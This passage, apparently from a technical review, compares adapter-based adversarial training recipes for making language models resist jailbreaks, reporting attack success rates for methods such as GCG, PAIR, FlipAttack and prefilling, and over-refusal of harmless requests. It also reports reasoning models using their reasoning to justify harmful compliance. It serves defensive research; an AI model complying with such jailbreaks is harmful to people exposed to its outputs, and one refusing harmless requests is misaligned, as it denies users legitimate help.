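
The adapter is about 1% the size of the matrices it modifies and less than 0.1% the size of the whole model, which has about 8 billion weights.

Most of the memory saving comes from the optimiser. Adam, the usual choice, stores two running averages for every weight it trains, in addition to the gradient. Stored as 32-bit numbers, the averages and gradients would take about 96 GB for all of Llama-3-8B and about 82 MB for this adapter. The adapter saves much less computation, because each training step still runs the whole model and passes gradients back through it. After training, developers can add the product $\frac{\alpha}{r}BA$ to $W$, so the finished model runs as fast as the original.

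### Three recipes

The table compares MixAT's settings with those of two other projects. In *Self-Mined Hardness for Safety Fine-Tuning*, Gupta, Shah and Zhang (2026) trained Llama-3-8B on jailbreaks that had worked on it only some of the time, each paired with a safe answer the model had generated. In *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) developed LATPC, which resembles ReFAT but removes the refusal feature only from the dimensions where harmful and harmless prompts differ most consistently.

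| Setting | MixAT | Self-mined hardness | LATPC, on Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank | as in CAT | 16 | 64 |
| Alpha | as in CAT | 32 | 128 |
| Location | as in CAT | query and value matrices | layers 8, 16, 24 and 30 |
| Learning rate | 0.0002 | 0.0001 | 0.00002 |
| Examples per update | 64 | 10 | 32 |
| Passes through the data | 2 | 1 | not stated |
| Precision of the frozen weights | 4-bit | 16-bit | not stated |

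Few of these values come from experiments. The MixAT team took most of their settings from CAT and cut the number of passes from five to two, though they did test 4-bit weights and changes to the strength of a finished adapter. Gupta and colleagues varied only the training data, which made their comparisons of data fair but doesn't show which adapter settings are best. Yi and colleagues took their choice of layers from Sheshadri and colleagues. In their own tests, they varied the simulated attack and a correction applied while the model runs.

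The learning rates differ by a factor of ten and the number of examples per update by a factor of six. Refusal training can evidently work with a wide range of settings. Comparing the three results wouldn't show which settings are better, because the projects also used different data, losses and tests.

### Adapters against full fine-tuning

The most direct comparison of adapters with full fine-tuning in safety training is *LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (Xue and Mirzasoleiman, 2025). It studies reasoning models, which write out their working before they answer. Refusal training often reduces their reasoning ability, a loss known as the "safety tax". Xue and Mirzasoleiman took three models of 7, 8 and 14 billion weights, already trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1, and fine-tuned them on harmful requests paired with refusals. For one version of each model, they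 updated all the weights over five passes through the data. For the other, they trained a rank-1 adapter over ten passes. They tested every version after each pass.

Full fine-tuning made the models much safer but worse at mathematics, science and programming. The adapters made them about as safe and kept their reasoning scores close to the originals. With adapters, the 14-billion-weight model did slightly worse than before on two programming tests, and the 8-billion-weight model did slightly worse on a mathematics test, while the smallest model improved on some tests.

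Xue and Mirzasoleiman think full fine-tuning makes many changes that refusal doesn't need. They measured the stable rank of the change in each matrix of the largest model:

$$\text{stable rank}=\frac{\sum_i\sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

Here $\sigma_1,\sigma_2,\dots$ are the sizes of the change along its independent directions, largest first. A change along one direction has a stable rank of 1, and a change spread equally over 50 directions has a stable rank of 50. Full fine-tuning produced stable ranks of about 40 to 100 in most layers. Earlier work had found that one or a few directions control refusal, so most of this change was probably unnecessary and could have damaged the weights used for reasoning.

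This result may not carry over to adversarial training on chat models. The training data contained no harmless examples, so only the adapter's small size protected the models' other abilities. In adversarial training, the retain term already provides some of that protection. Xue and Mirzasoleiman considered jailbreaks out of scope, so they tested safety with plain harmful requests, and they did not count refusals of harmless requests. They also found that the adapter's advantage largely disappeared when they trained an ordinary instruction-tuned model, which is the usual starting point for the methods described so far.

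The main reason to use an adapter in adversarial training is still that it saves memory. To show that it also makes the model safer or more useful, someone would have to train the same model on the same adversarial prompts, once with an adapter and once with full fine-tuning, and compare the results at the same rate of over-refusal.

### Rank

Xue and Mirzasoleiman also tested several ranks on the 14-billion-weight model. They plotted reasoning against safety after each of the ten passes and compared the best combinations each rank achieved. Rank 1 did best on AIME, a mathematics competition, and was at or near the top on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. AIME has only 30 problems a year, so each problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, and rank 1's lead there may be chance. The results are stronger evidence that rank 1 is enough for this task than that higher ranks do harm.

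They explain the result with a simplified model based on linear regression, in which training on one task can damage another. If the adapter's rank is higher than the new task needs, the damage is roughly

$$\text{damage to existing ability}\;\propto\;\frac{\text{rank}-\text{rank needed}}{\text{intrinsic dimension of that ability}}$$

An ability's intrinsic dimension is the number of independent directions it uses. If refusal needs only rank 1 and the adapter has rank 16, an ability that uses 150 directions would suffer ten times as much damage as one that uses 1,500. This could explain why the adapter protected reasoning, which probably uses many directions, but gave little benefit on the instruction-tuned model. The explanation is tentative because nobody knows the intrinsic dimension of either ability.

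*Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) reaches a related conclusion by comparing gradients, the directions in which training pushes the weights. Training on ordinary tasks pushes the weights in a much wider range of directions than safety training does, and the two often oppose each other. A low rank can prevent incidental damage from changes that refusal doesn't need, but it can't remove the conflict when the same change that makes the model refuse harmful requests also makes it less helpful.

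Resisting jailbreaks may also take a higher rank than refusing plain requests. A model that complies with plain requests may need to learn only one new response, but Chen and colleagues found more than a hundred directions in Llama-3-8B's activations that could each undo a refusal. Rank 1 could still be enough, because an adapter usually changes dozens of matrices differently, and the combined effect can be much more complex than any single change. But Xue and Mirzasoleiman's result can't show whether it is enough, and none of MixAT, LATPC or the experiments by Gupta and colleagues varied the rank.

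A fair test would also need to control for alpha. If alpha stays at 32, the factor $\alpha/r$ is 32 at rank 1 and 0.5 at rank 64, so the two adapters differ in strength as well as in rank. Comparing the best results over many passes, as Xue and Mirzasoleiman did, reduces this problem because the weaker adapter has more time to reach its best result.

### Which matrices and layers

Each layer of these models has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. In Llama and Qwen models, the MLP has three matrices. The up and gate projections expand the token's vector, and the down projection shrinks it back to its original size.

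On the 14-billion-weight model, Xue and Mirzasoleiman found that rank-1 adapters on the MLPs alone did about as well as adapters on both parts. Training only the up projection gave a better balance of safety and reasoning than training all three MLP matrices, while training only the gate or down projection gave a worse one. They also report that adapting 16 middle layers was often enough and worked better than adapting early or late layers. This fits earlier findings that models represent harmfulness most clearly in their middle layers.

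These choices affect the adapter's size as much as the rank does. On Llama-3-8B, a rank-1 adapter on all three MLP matrices in every layer would have about 1.8 million trainable weights. An adapter on the up projections alone would have about 590,000, less than a tenth as many as the rank-16 attention adapter counted above.

Gupta and colleagues adapted only the attention matrices, not the MLP. Their models still became much harder to jailbreak, so adapting the MLP isn't essential for that. But they didn't compare this with adapting other parts of the model, and an MLP adapter might have made the models refuse fewer harmless requests.

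The adapters' location matters more when training perturbs activations, because a perturbation affects only the layers after it. If the perturbation is applied at layer 16, an adapter in layer 8 has already run, so only later adapters can respond. LATPC spreads its adapters from layer 8 to layer 30 of Llama-3-8B.

LATPC's overall results are poor evidence for this choice of layers, because they also depend on a separate correction. When the finished model runs, LATPC moves the activations of some prompts towards those of harmless prompts to reduce over-refusal. Yi and colleagues tested Llama-3-8B with and without this correction against an adaptive attack, which searches for a prompt template that works on that model.

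| Version | ASR, adaptive attack | Harmless OR-Bench requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 91.8% | 10.0% |
| LATPC without the correction | 67.9% | 52.3% |
| Full LATPC | 13.8% | 36.2% |

OR-Bench contains harmless requests that look harmful. (The main results give the last figure as 26.2%, with no explanation for the difference.) The adapter alone stopped only about a quarter of the successful attacks and made the model refuse more than half of the harmless requests. Surprisingly, a correction meant to reduce refusals also made the attack much less successful, but on Mistral-7B it raised the attack success rate from 10.7% to 26.4%.

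### Alpha and the strength of a finished adapter

During training, alpha has much the same effect as the learning rate. Adam takes steps of roughly the same size whatever the size of the gradient, so doubling alpha roughly doubles the effect of each early step on the model. A developer who is already tuning the learning rate therefore probably has little to gain by tuning alpha too. Gupta et al. and Yi et al. both set alpha to twice the rank, which makes $\alpha/r$ equal to 2, and neither group tested other values.

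After training, however, changing the strength is a cheap way to adjust the balance between safety and usefulness. The MixAT team multiplied the finished adapter by a constant $\lambda$:

$$W'=W+\lambda\,\frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA$$

Multiplying the adapter's weights by $\lambda$ gives the starting model at $\lambda=0$ and the trained model at $\lambda=1$. Zephyr-7B was tested with a MixAT adapter and with a CAT adapter, raising $\lambda$ from 0 to 1.5 in steps of 0.25.

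Increasing the adapter's strength lowered the attack success rate, more steeply for MixAT than for CAT. At strengths between 0 and 1, usefulness fell only a little and on some tasks rose slightly. Above 1, the models became significantly less useful because they refused too many harmless requests. *MIXAT* concludes that strengths between 0.5 and 1 gave good robustness with little loss of usefulness. The test was small and covered only one starting model, so the best value within that range is uncertain.

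Scaling the adapter takes no further training, so one run can produce a series of models. It would also make comparisons between defences fairer. If one model resists more attacks than another but also refuses more harmless requests, a developer could weaken the first model's adapter until both refuse the same number of harmless requests, then compare their attack success rates.

Setting $\lambda$ to 0.5 gives the average of the starting and trained weights. Kim, Kwak and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Safety in LLM Fine-tuning*, used the same kind of averaging for the opposite purpose, to restore refusals that fine-tuning on harmless data had weakened. Mixing the original weights back in lowered the attack success rate, while the models' usefulness stayed fairly steady. In refusal training, the adapter provides the added safety, so moving back towards the starting weights reduces it.

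### Learning rate, batch size and number of updates

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights, and the batch size is the number of examples used in each update. Kim and colleagues studied these settings most systematically, but they examined how harmless fine-tuning reduces safety, not how best to train new refusals.

One study fine-tuned chat models, mainly Llama-2-7B, on public collections of ordinary instructions. After training on a collection called Dolly with common settings, the attack success rate on plain harmful requests was 16.0%. The best settings found lowered the rate to 4.6% and raised the score on MT-Bench, the conversation test, from 4.5 to 4.9. With another collection, Alpaca, the rate fell from 18.5% to 8.1%, but the MT-Bench score also fell, from 5.0 to 4.7.

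Lower learning rates and larger batches both helped. At a learning rate of 0.00005, the attack success rate stayed high however long the training lasted. With a lower learning rate, the reported attack success rate fell from 15.6% to 8.6%, at similar or better usefulness. Gradient accumulation, which adds up the gradients from several small batches before each update, also helped, as expected, because accumulating over five batches of 16 is almost the same as using one batch of 80.

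The effect of batch size is hard to separate from the effect of the number of updates. Dolly has about 14,400 examples, so one pass takes 900 updates with batches of 16 but 56 with batches of 256. Fewer updates usually leave the weights closer to where they started, which would preserve refusals whatever the batch size. Kim and colleagues trained for more passes with the gentler settings to compensate, and still found less damage at similar usefulness.

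These attack success rates come from matching refusal phrases, a method that Chao and colleagues found very inaccurate. GPT-4o's ratings of the answers also improved, but much less, from 1.59 to 1.34 on a scale from 1 (safest) to 5 (most harmful). The 4.6% was the best result from a search over many settings, so some of the improvement may be luck.

The table compares ordinary full fine-tuning on Dolly with three alternatives. The third uses a moving average of the weights, which is meant to keep the model close to its starting point.

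| Training on Dolly | ASR, plain requests | ASR, WildJailbreak | WildJailbreak harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 16.0% | 57.5% | 80.5% |
| Full fine-tuning, best settings | 4.6% | 48.9% | 74.8% |
| Low-rank adapter | 3.7% | 44.4% | 73.3% |
| Moving average | 2.5% | 37.3% | 80.0% |

The adapter preserved refusals slightly better than the best settings for full fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the adapter changing the weights less, since models whose weights had moved further generally had higher attack success rates. But the adapted model answered fewer harmless prompts than the ordinary fine-tuned one. Llama-2-7B was overcautious to begin with, so training that stays close to it probably preserves its mistaken refusals along with the correct ones. Both alternatives to ordinary fine-tuning greatly reduced compliance with plain requests, but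 more than 40% of the jailbreaks still worked.

The moving average did best overall, but the reason isn't clear from the printed formula. In that formula, each update keeps a quarter of the old average and takes the other three-quarters from the current weights, so after five updates the starting weights would directly contribute only about 0.1% of the average. The actual procedure may differ from the formula, so anyone who wants to use it for an adapter should check the code first.

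Kim and colleagues suggest that models refuse harmful requests only within a fairly small region around their original weights. When they added enough random noise to the weights to eliminate refusals, the models became only slightly less useful. This would explain the finding in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* that later fine-tuning can undo refusals, even on a few harmless examples.

These findings do not apply directly to refusal training. Small weight changes preserve the refusals a model already has, but refusal training is meant to change how the model responds to jailbreaks, and a very low learning rate could leave it almost as vulnerable as before. The findings apply more directly to the retain set, where the choice of data may matter more than the optimiser. Kim and colleagues measured an attack success rate of 0.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on 15,000 examples from a third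 dataset, ORCA, and 0.2% after fine-tuning on 50,000.

The number of harmful examples in a batch also depends on how each project mixes harmful and harmless data. Seven-eighths of CAT's training examples are harmless, so if MixAT kept the same mix, each of its batches of 64 contains about eight harmful requests. LATPC uses equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests, so each batch of 32 contains about 16 harmful ones. When Gupta and colleagues trained on harmful prompts alone, all ten examples in a batch were harmful. The three projects therefore differ much less in harmful examples per update than in the batch sizes listed in the table of recipes.

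The best evidence on the number of updates in adversarial training comes from two versions of CAT that the MixAT team trained on Zephyr-7B:

| Updates | At-least-one ASR | XSTest harmless questions answered | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 300 | 75.0% | 45.6% | 56.2% |
| 760 | 67.5% | 50.0% | 54.5% |

The longer training lowered at-least-one ASR by three requests out of 40, which is well within the variation between repeated attacks on the same model. It also lowered the MMLU score by 1.7 percentage points. More than doubling the training therefore had no clear benefit and may have made the model lose some knowledge, though each row is a single run and results also vary with the random seed.

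Gupta and colleagues stopped even earlier, reporting results from halfway through one pass, after about 120 updates on harmful prompts. The model already refused most of the prompts in the second half at least 95% of the time. When harder prompts come first like this, later updates teach the model less, so the right number of updates depends on the prompts as well as the learning rate.

### Quantisation

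Quantisation stores weights with fewer bits to save memory. A 4-bit weight can take 16 values, so the program rounds each original weight to the nearest of these and stores a shared scale for each group of weights. This cuts the storage for Zephyr-7B from about 14 GB to less than 4 GB. The adapter stays at higher precision because rounding would erase its small updates. Training still needs memory for activations and gradients, and MixAT used 47 GB on this model even with 4-bit weights.

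An adapter trained on rounded weights may partly compensate for the rounding errors, so it could behave differently on the original weights. MixAT normally trained and tested its adapters on models with weights rounded to 4 bits. To check whether the rounding mattered, it also trained adapters on the unrounded Zephyr-7B and tested them with and without rounding.

| Method | 4-bit in training | 4-bit in testing | At-least-one ASR | XSTest harmless questions answered | MMLU score |
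|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MixAT | yes | yes | 15.0% | 74.0% | 55.8% |
| MixAT | no | yes | 15.0% | 55.2% | 56.3% |
| MixAT | no | no | 22.5% | 54.8% | 57.9% |
| CAT | yes | yes | 67.5% | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| CAT | no | yes | 87.5% | 47.6% | 55.0% |
| CAT | no | no | 90.0% | 50.8% | 56.9% |

*MIXAT* concludes that quantisation, in both training and testing, slightly improves robustness but reduces the model's abilities. The loss of ability is fairly clear, since quantisation also lowered the undefended model's MMLU score from 58.1% to 56.2%, a larger drop than the MixAT adapter caused. The gain in robustness is less certain. In 4-bit testing, the MixAT versions trained in 4-bit and full precision had the same at-least-one ASR, and attacks succeeded on only three more of the 40 requests when testing was done without quantisation. The difference between 4-bit and full-precision training was larger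 for CAT, at eight requests, but results from repeated attacks on another CAT model varied even more.

Developers who are short of memory may well train the adapter on 4-bit weights, then add it to the original weights before releasing the model. None of the six rows covers this combination, so developers who use it should repeat both the attacks and the over-refusal tests on the version they intend to release.

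## How the starting model changes the result

The same training recipe can leave one model hard to jailbreak and another still failing on half of the test requests. The difference could come from the starting model's earlier safety training, its size, its family (such as Llama or Qwen), or whether it reasons before answering.

A starting model that has already had safety training has fewer failures to fix, and more refusal training could make it refuse more harmless requests. A larger model may be better at telling a harmful request from a similar harmless one, but it can also follow complicated disguised requests that would confuse a small model. Model families differ in their training data, so a retain set that suits one family may change another's style. Written reasoning gives a model more chance to recognise a disguised request, but also more chance to produce a justification for answering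 it.

### One recipe on six models

*MIXAT* provides the best evidence because it applies one recipe to six models. It again reports at-least-one ASR across seven attacks on 40 HarmBench requests.

| Starting model | ASR on plain requests, before | At-least-one ASR, before | At-least-one ASR, after | XSTest harmless questions answered, before | XSTest harmless questions answered, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
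| Zephyr-7B | 85.0% | 100% | 15.0% | 98.8% | 74.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 80.0% | 100% | 52.5% | 99.2% | 55.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.0% | 90.0% | 25.0% | 98.0% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 30.0% | 100% | 12.5% | 94.4% | 59.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 15.0% | 100% | 15.0% | 99.2% | 40.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 10.0% | 100% | 7.5% | 98.8% | 47.2% |

A model's vulnerability before training doesn't predict its vulnerability afterwards. Five of the six models started with an at-least-one ASR of 100% and ended between 7.5% and 52.5%. Llama-3-8B started lowest and ended second highest. At-least-one ASR can't distinguish between models that all start at 100%, but the average ASR over the seven attacks doesn't predict the result any better. Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B started with similar averages, 90% and 88%, and ended at 2.5% and 15%.

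After training, only Mistral-7B was clearly more vulnerable than the other models. At least one attack succeeded on 21 of its 40 requests, compared with 3 to 10 for the others. Chance could largely explain the differences among those other models. GCG was the most successful attack on the trained Mistral-7B, at 40%, followed by PAIR at 25%.

Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B are the closest comparison because their developers fine-tuned both from the same pretrained model. The difference in their results therefore probably comes from their later training or from how well the recipe suited each model. The MixAT team made most of its design choices on Zephyr-7B, which would favour that model. Xhonneux and colleagues, whose settings the team largely followed, had used a smaller perturbation limit for Mistral-7B than for Zephyr-7B.

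Testing on a single starting model can also give the wrong impression of a method's drawbacks. The next table shows results for the same six models after training on rewordings alone and on perturbations alone (CAT).

| Starting model | At-least-one ASR, rewordings | At-least-one ASR, CAT | XSTest harmless questions answered, rewordings | XSTest harmless questions answered, CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
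| Zephyr-7B | 77.5% | 67.5% | 94.0% | 50.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 100% | 95.0% | 85.2% | 68.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | 70.0% | 82.5% | 84.4% | 48.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5% | 82.5% | 92.4% | 73.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 85.0% | 92.5% | 71.6% | 52.4% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 100% | 82.5% | 92.0% | 42.0% |

MixAT was more robust than CAT on all six models, by at least 42 percentage points, but its effect on over-refusal depended on the model. It answered many more harmless questions than CAT on Zephyr-7B and slightly more on Qwen2.5-32B, but between 8 and 14 percentage points fewer on the other four. Someone who tested only Zephyr-7B would conclude that MixAT was better on both measures.

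Training on rewordings alone made Qwen2.5-32B more vulnerable to AutoDAN, whose success rate rose from 17.5% to 55%, or from 7 requests to 22. The same training reduced AutoDAN's success rate on Zephyr-7B from 90% to 2.5%.

The retain set also affected the models differently. MixAT lowered Zephyr-7B's MT-Bench score from 61.4 to 54.3 out of 100 and Mistral-7B's from 60.0 to 52.1. Scores fell much further for Qwen2.5-14B, from 85.3 to 62.3, and Llama-3-8B, from 73.3 to 55.6. All four were trained to imitate the conversations in UltraChat200k, which probably lowers a model's score more when its own answers are better than those in the set. Perturbations can't be the whole cause, because Qwen2.5-14B also dropped to 71.8 after training on rewordings alone. With the KL version of LAT, it scored 82.6.

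These results don't separate the effect of a model's size from the effect of its family, because the two largest models are both Qwen and the other four, with 7 or 8 billion weights, are Mistral or Llama models. Within the Qwen family, six requests succeeded against the model with 14 billion weights and three against the one with 32 billion, a difference that could be chance. Llama-3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which are the same size, differed by five requests. Hu and colleagues' two models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, also differ in both size and family. Gupta and colleagues tested only two sizes, 3 and 8 billion weights.

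### Earlier safety training

Researchers can study earlier safety training separately by testing one model at several stages of its development. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) did this with Tulu 3, a model with 8 billion weights built on Llama 3.1. Tulu 3's developers released a version after each stage of training. The table gives attack success rates on 200 HarmBench behaviours after ten attempts, or ten optimisation steps for GCG. The template attack uses one of eight standard ways to disguise a request, such as role play or encoding.

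| Stage of training | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| DPO | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 54% | 79% | 90% |

In Ehghaghi and colleagues' experiment, supervised fine-tuning made the model much safer, and the two later stages undid much of that. A developer who starts from the final version therefore has more to fix than one who starts from the fine-tuned version. Fitting the adapter last seems sensible, because later training could weaken the new refusals too. The experiment didn't include training adapters, so it shows only how much there is to fix after each stage.

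A starting model with more safety training doesn't always have less room to improve. Ehghaghi and colleagues also compared Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training by reinforcement learning. The extra training reduced PAIR's success rate from 98% to 75% but raised GCG's from 36% to 67%, and the template attack's rate barely changed. They attribute this to the training data, which contained natural-language attacks rather than the gibberish that GCG produces. That would explain why the extra training didn't help against GCG, but not why it made the model more vulnerable.

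How much over-refusal increases may depend more predictably on a model's earlier safety training. In *MIXAT*, Zephyr-7B and Mistral-7B initially answered most plain harmful requests, and after training they still answered an average of 65% of XSTest's harmless questions. The other four models, which already refused most plain harmful requests, answered an average of 47% of the harmless questions after training. This fits the idea that refusal training makes already cautious models refuse too many harmless requests. The evidence is weak, however, because it covers only six models, and three training runs on Zephyr-7B gave scores between 63% and 88%.

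### Five defences on five models

A second comparison, *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (Coalson and Hong, 2026), covers more defences. It tests five defences, including CAT and LAT, on five instruction-tuned models that had already been trained to refuse. Augmented refusal training teaches the model to refuse after a harmful answer has begun. DeepRefusal, like ReFAT, trains the model to refuse while its refusal direction is removed, but it removes the direction at random layers and tokens.

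The fifth defence is Coalson and Hong's own, fail-closed alignment, which extends this idea from one refusal direction to several. Each of ten rounds has three steps:

1. The program searches for a direction that controls refusal in the current model.
2. It removes this direction, and all those found in earlier rounds, from the activations on harmful prompts.
3. It trains the model to refuse without them, with a KL retain term on harmless prompts.

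The model should end up with several independent ways to refuse, so that a jailbreak has to suppress all of them. Each cell in the table shows the average attack success rate (ASR) over six attacks, followed by the share of 50 harmless XSTest questions that the model answered.

| Training | Llama-2-7B | Llama-3-8B | Gemma 2 2B | Gemma 2 9B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2% / 72% | 10.9% / 98% | 40.9% / 98% | 47.5% / 100% | 28.5% / 94% |
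| Augmented refusal training | 2.2% / 30% | 2.2% / 26% | 2.6% / 40% | 39.6% / 100% | 9.0% / 98% |
| CAT | 8.8% / 20% | 3.0% / 18% | 3.4% / 64% | 6.6% / 72% | 1.0% / 58% |
| LAT | 1.3% / 10% | 2.0% / 60% | 3.3% / 76% | 3.2% / 74% | 0.6% / 86% |
| DeepRefusal | 1.9% / 60% | 1.8% / 70% | 2.5% / 34% | 7.4% / 62% | 2.7% / 72% |
| Fail-closed alignment | 1.0% / 46% | 0.5% / 92% | 1.1% / 88% | 4.6% / 76% | 1.1% / 96% |

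Fail-closed alignment had the lowest average ASR on three of the five models, and LAT had the lowest on the other two. Across all five, the difference between the two wasn't statistically significant. Fail-closed alignment generally preserved more helpfulness, but its training data included 200 of XSTest's 250 harmless questions. Testing used the other 50, so this part of the comparison favours it.

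The two Llama models were the hardest to attack before the defences were applied and the most prone to over-refusal afterwards. On average across the five defences, Llama-2-7B answered 33% of the harmless questions and Llama-3-8B 53%, compared with 60% to 82% for the others. This supports the pattern in the *MIXAT* results, although Qwen2.5-14B fits it less well. It answered only 40% of XSTest's harmless questions after MixAT, but 58% to 98% after these five defences.

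The training recipe may also need to change for an overcautious model such as Llama-2-7B, which refused 28% of the harmless questions before any training. The KL term would have preserved those mistakes, so Coalson and Hong replaced it with ordinary fine-tuning on Llama-3-8B's answers to the XSTest questions. Llama-2-7B still answered fewer of these questions after training than before.

The most surprising failure was augmented refusal training on Gemma 2 9B. It lowered the average ASR by only eight points, although it had nearly eliminated successful attacks on the smaller Gemma 2 2B. FlipAttack, which scrambles the request and relies on the model to unscramble it, succeeded 82% of the time both before and after training. Coalson and Hong found that this attack almost entirely suppressed the trained model's refusal direction. Restoring that direction while the model answered cut the attack's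 success rate to zero, whereas adding a random vector of the same length left it at 80%. The training had evidently left this model dependent on a single direction to refuse requests.

A model-specific weakness may also not show in a good average. After fail-closed alignment, Llama-3-8B had the lowest average attack success rate (ASR) of the five models, but prefilling the start of a harmful answer still succeeded on it at least 83.5% of the time. The same attack succeeded no more than 5.5% of the time on the two Gemma models and Qwen2.5-14B.

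The ASRs in this table aren't comparable with those in *MIXAT*, partly because an average over attacks is always lower than at-least-one ASR unless every attack succeeds on the same requests. The attacks also seem to have been much weaker here. PAIR succeeded on 27% of requests with the undefended Qwen2.5-14B, compared with 82.5% in *MIXAT*. After CAT, it succeeded on 3.5% here and 72.5% in *MIXAT*.

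Coalson and Hong used full fine-tuning for four of the models and a rank-128 adapter for Qwen2.5-14B. They also tried the adapter on Llama-3-8B and Gemma 2 9B, where ASR and general accuracy were both within about 0.6 percentage points of the full fine-tuning results. The adapter also reduced over-refusal, raising average compliance on XSTest and ordinary instructions from 95.2% to 97.2% for Llama-3-8B and from 86.1% to 94.4% for Gemma 2 9B. These results are better evidence for using adapters in adversarial training than the earlier results on plain requests, though they cover only one defence and two models.

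The models in both comparisons date from 2023 and 2024, and the largest has 32 billion weights. Coalson and Hong also tested one newer model, IBM's Granite-4.1-8B, using adapters. Its average ASR was 46.0% without a defence, 1.9% after fail-closed alignment and 0.7% after DeepRefusal. It answered 94% of the harmless XSTest questions before training, 100% after fail-closed alignment and 38% after DeepRefusal. Granite was about as vulnerable as Gemma 2 9B before training, and the choice of defence affected over-refusal far more than robustness.

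### Size within one family

Gemma 2 2B and 9B belong to the same family, so comparing them isolates the effect of size better than comparing the models in *MIXAT*. After training, the 9B model was more vulnerable than the 2B model with four of the five defences and about equally vulnerable with LAT. It also over-refused less with three of them, so it may be more vulnerable partly because it refuses less in general. Another likely reason is that the larger model is better at restoring scrambled text. Before training, FlipAttack, which scrambles the request, succeeded on 21% of requests with the 2B model and 82% with the 9B model.

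Ehghaghi and colleagues found that the benefit of size depends on the attack. They tested three Qwen2.5 models without any extra refusal training:

| Model size | GCG | PAIR | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 99% | 99% | 99% |
| 3 billion weights | 81% | 97% | 98% |
| 7 billion weights | 73% | 97% | 94% |

GCG was less effective against larger models, but PAIR and the templates still worked nearly every time. The computation GCG needed to succeed on half of the requests rose 20-fold from the smallest model to the largest. Most of that rise comes from running a model with about 15 times as many weights, and would have occurred even if the larger model were no more resistant to the attack.

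The most systematic study of model size and adversarial training used classifiers instead of chat models. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) trained models to sort text into two classes, such as spam and ordinary email. An attack succeeded if it made a model mislabel text it had labeled correctly. Even the smallest models in the Pythia family could do some of these tasks well, so the researchers could test models with 7.6 million to 11.6 billion weights.

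In each round of adversarial training, the program attacked 200 examples using the current model and added the results to a pool. It then trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from this pool and from unaltered text. On several tasks, five rounds cut the attack success rate from above 90% to below 20%.

Howe and colleagues found that larger models needed fewer rounds of training to become as robust as smaller ones, but more computation in total because each round required more. Models that were more robust before training stayed ahead, but their lead didn't grow. In *MIXAT*, by contrast, the robustness ranking before training didn't hold afterward. Howe and colleagues compared models from one family on one task at a time, so the mixture of families in *MIXAT* may have hidden a similar pattern.

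Before adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On the spam task, GCG succeeded more often against a Pythia model with 6.7 billion weights than against one with 124 million. But when Howe and colleagues attacked Qwen2.5 chat models that had already received safety training, the larger models consistently resisted better. They suggest that larger models learn more from the same safety training, which is consistent with larger models needing fewer rounds of adversarial training.

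Larger models' robustness also transferred better to a changed attack. The training attacks placed the adversarial string at the end of the prompt. When the string was 90% of the way through instead, large models kept most of their protection, while small models improved slowly or stopped improving. No model was reliably robust when the string came at the start.

These experiments also compared how quickly attack and defence costs grow. For a fixed attack success rate, the relation was roughly

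$$A\propto D^{s},\qquad s<1$$

where $D$ is the computation spent on adversarial training and $A$ is the computation that an attacker needs. If $s$ were 0.5, a defender who spent four times as much would force the attacker to spend only twice as much. The attacker had this advantage at every size tested, but larger models started from a better position, so the balance could eventually shift to the defender.

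It is unclear how far these findings apply to refusals. Accuracy on unaltered text usually stayed the same or improved, but this is weak evidence about over-refusal, because ordinary emails aren't written to resemble spam. In refusal training, the most certain effect of model size is that each update costs more for a larger model. Training with MixAT took about 2 hours on one H200 GPU for Zephyr-7B, at an estimated cost of $11, and just over 5 hours on two H200s for Qwen2.5-32B, at an estimated $53.

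### Models that reason before answering

If the starting model is a reasoning model, developers would probably need training examples with written reasoning for both harmful and harmless prompts. If every safe answer is an immediate refusal, the model learns to skip its reasoning whenever a request looks dangerous, so it can't use that reasoning to check whether the request really is harmful. If the retain set contains ordinary conversations without reasoning, the model may also start to skip it on harmless problems.

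Training a model to reason can also weaken refusals it already has. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) examines models that, after training on harmless mathematics or programming problems, use their reasoning to justify complying with harmful requests. The experiments use 313 plainly harmful requests and limit the reasoning to 500 tokens. GPT-5 labels the sentences in which the model justifies complying. It detected whether such sentences were present with 93.9% precision and 93.0% recall. The weakening of refusals is another reason to fit the refusal adapter after reasoning training, and to check the reasoning as well as the final answer.

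There is still little evidence on training these models to refuse. Xue and Mirzasoleiman's results with low-rank adapters cover only plain harmful requests. *When Models Outthink Their Safety* (2025) comes closer to adversarial training. It trains Qwen3 models on 15,000 harmful queries from public datasets, then tests them on two jailbreak benchmarks and on mathematics, science and programming. These tests can show whether safety training reduces reasoning ability, but not whether it makes the models refuse harmless requests more often.

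Neither *MIXAT* nor Coalson and Hong's comparison includes a reasoning model. Coalson and Hong left out reasoning models because few jailbreaks and benchmarks were designed for them. They also warn that these models may represent refusal in ways that removing a direction can't capture, in which case fail-closed alignment might not work on them. MixAT doesn't depend on a refusal direction, but training on its fixed one-sentence refusal would teach a reasoning model to answer without reasoning first.

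## Controls that show what caused the gain

Most of the results so far compare a model before and after training. A drop in the attack success rate (ASR) could come from the adversarial prompts or from anything else that changed between the two tests. To separate these causes, researchers train more copies of the starting model, called the arms of the experiment, on data that omits or replaces one component at a time.

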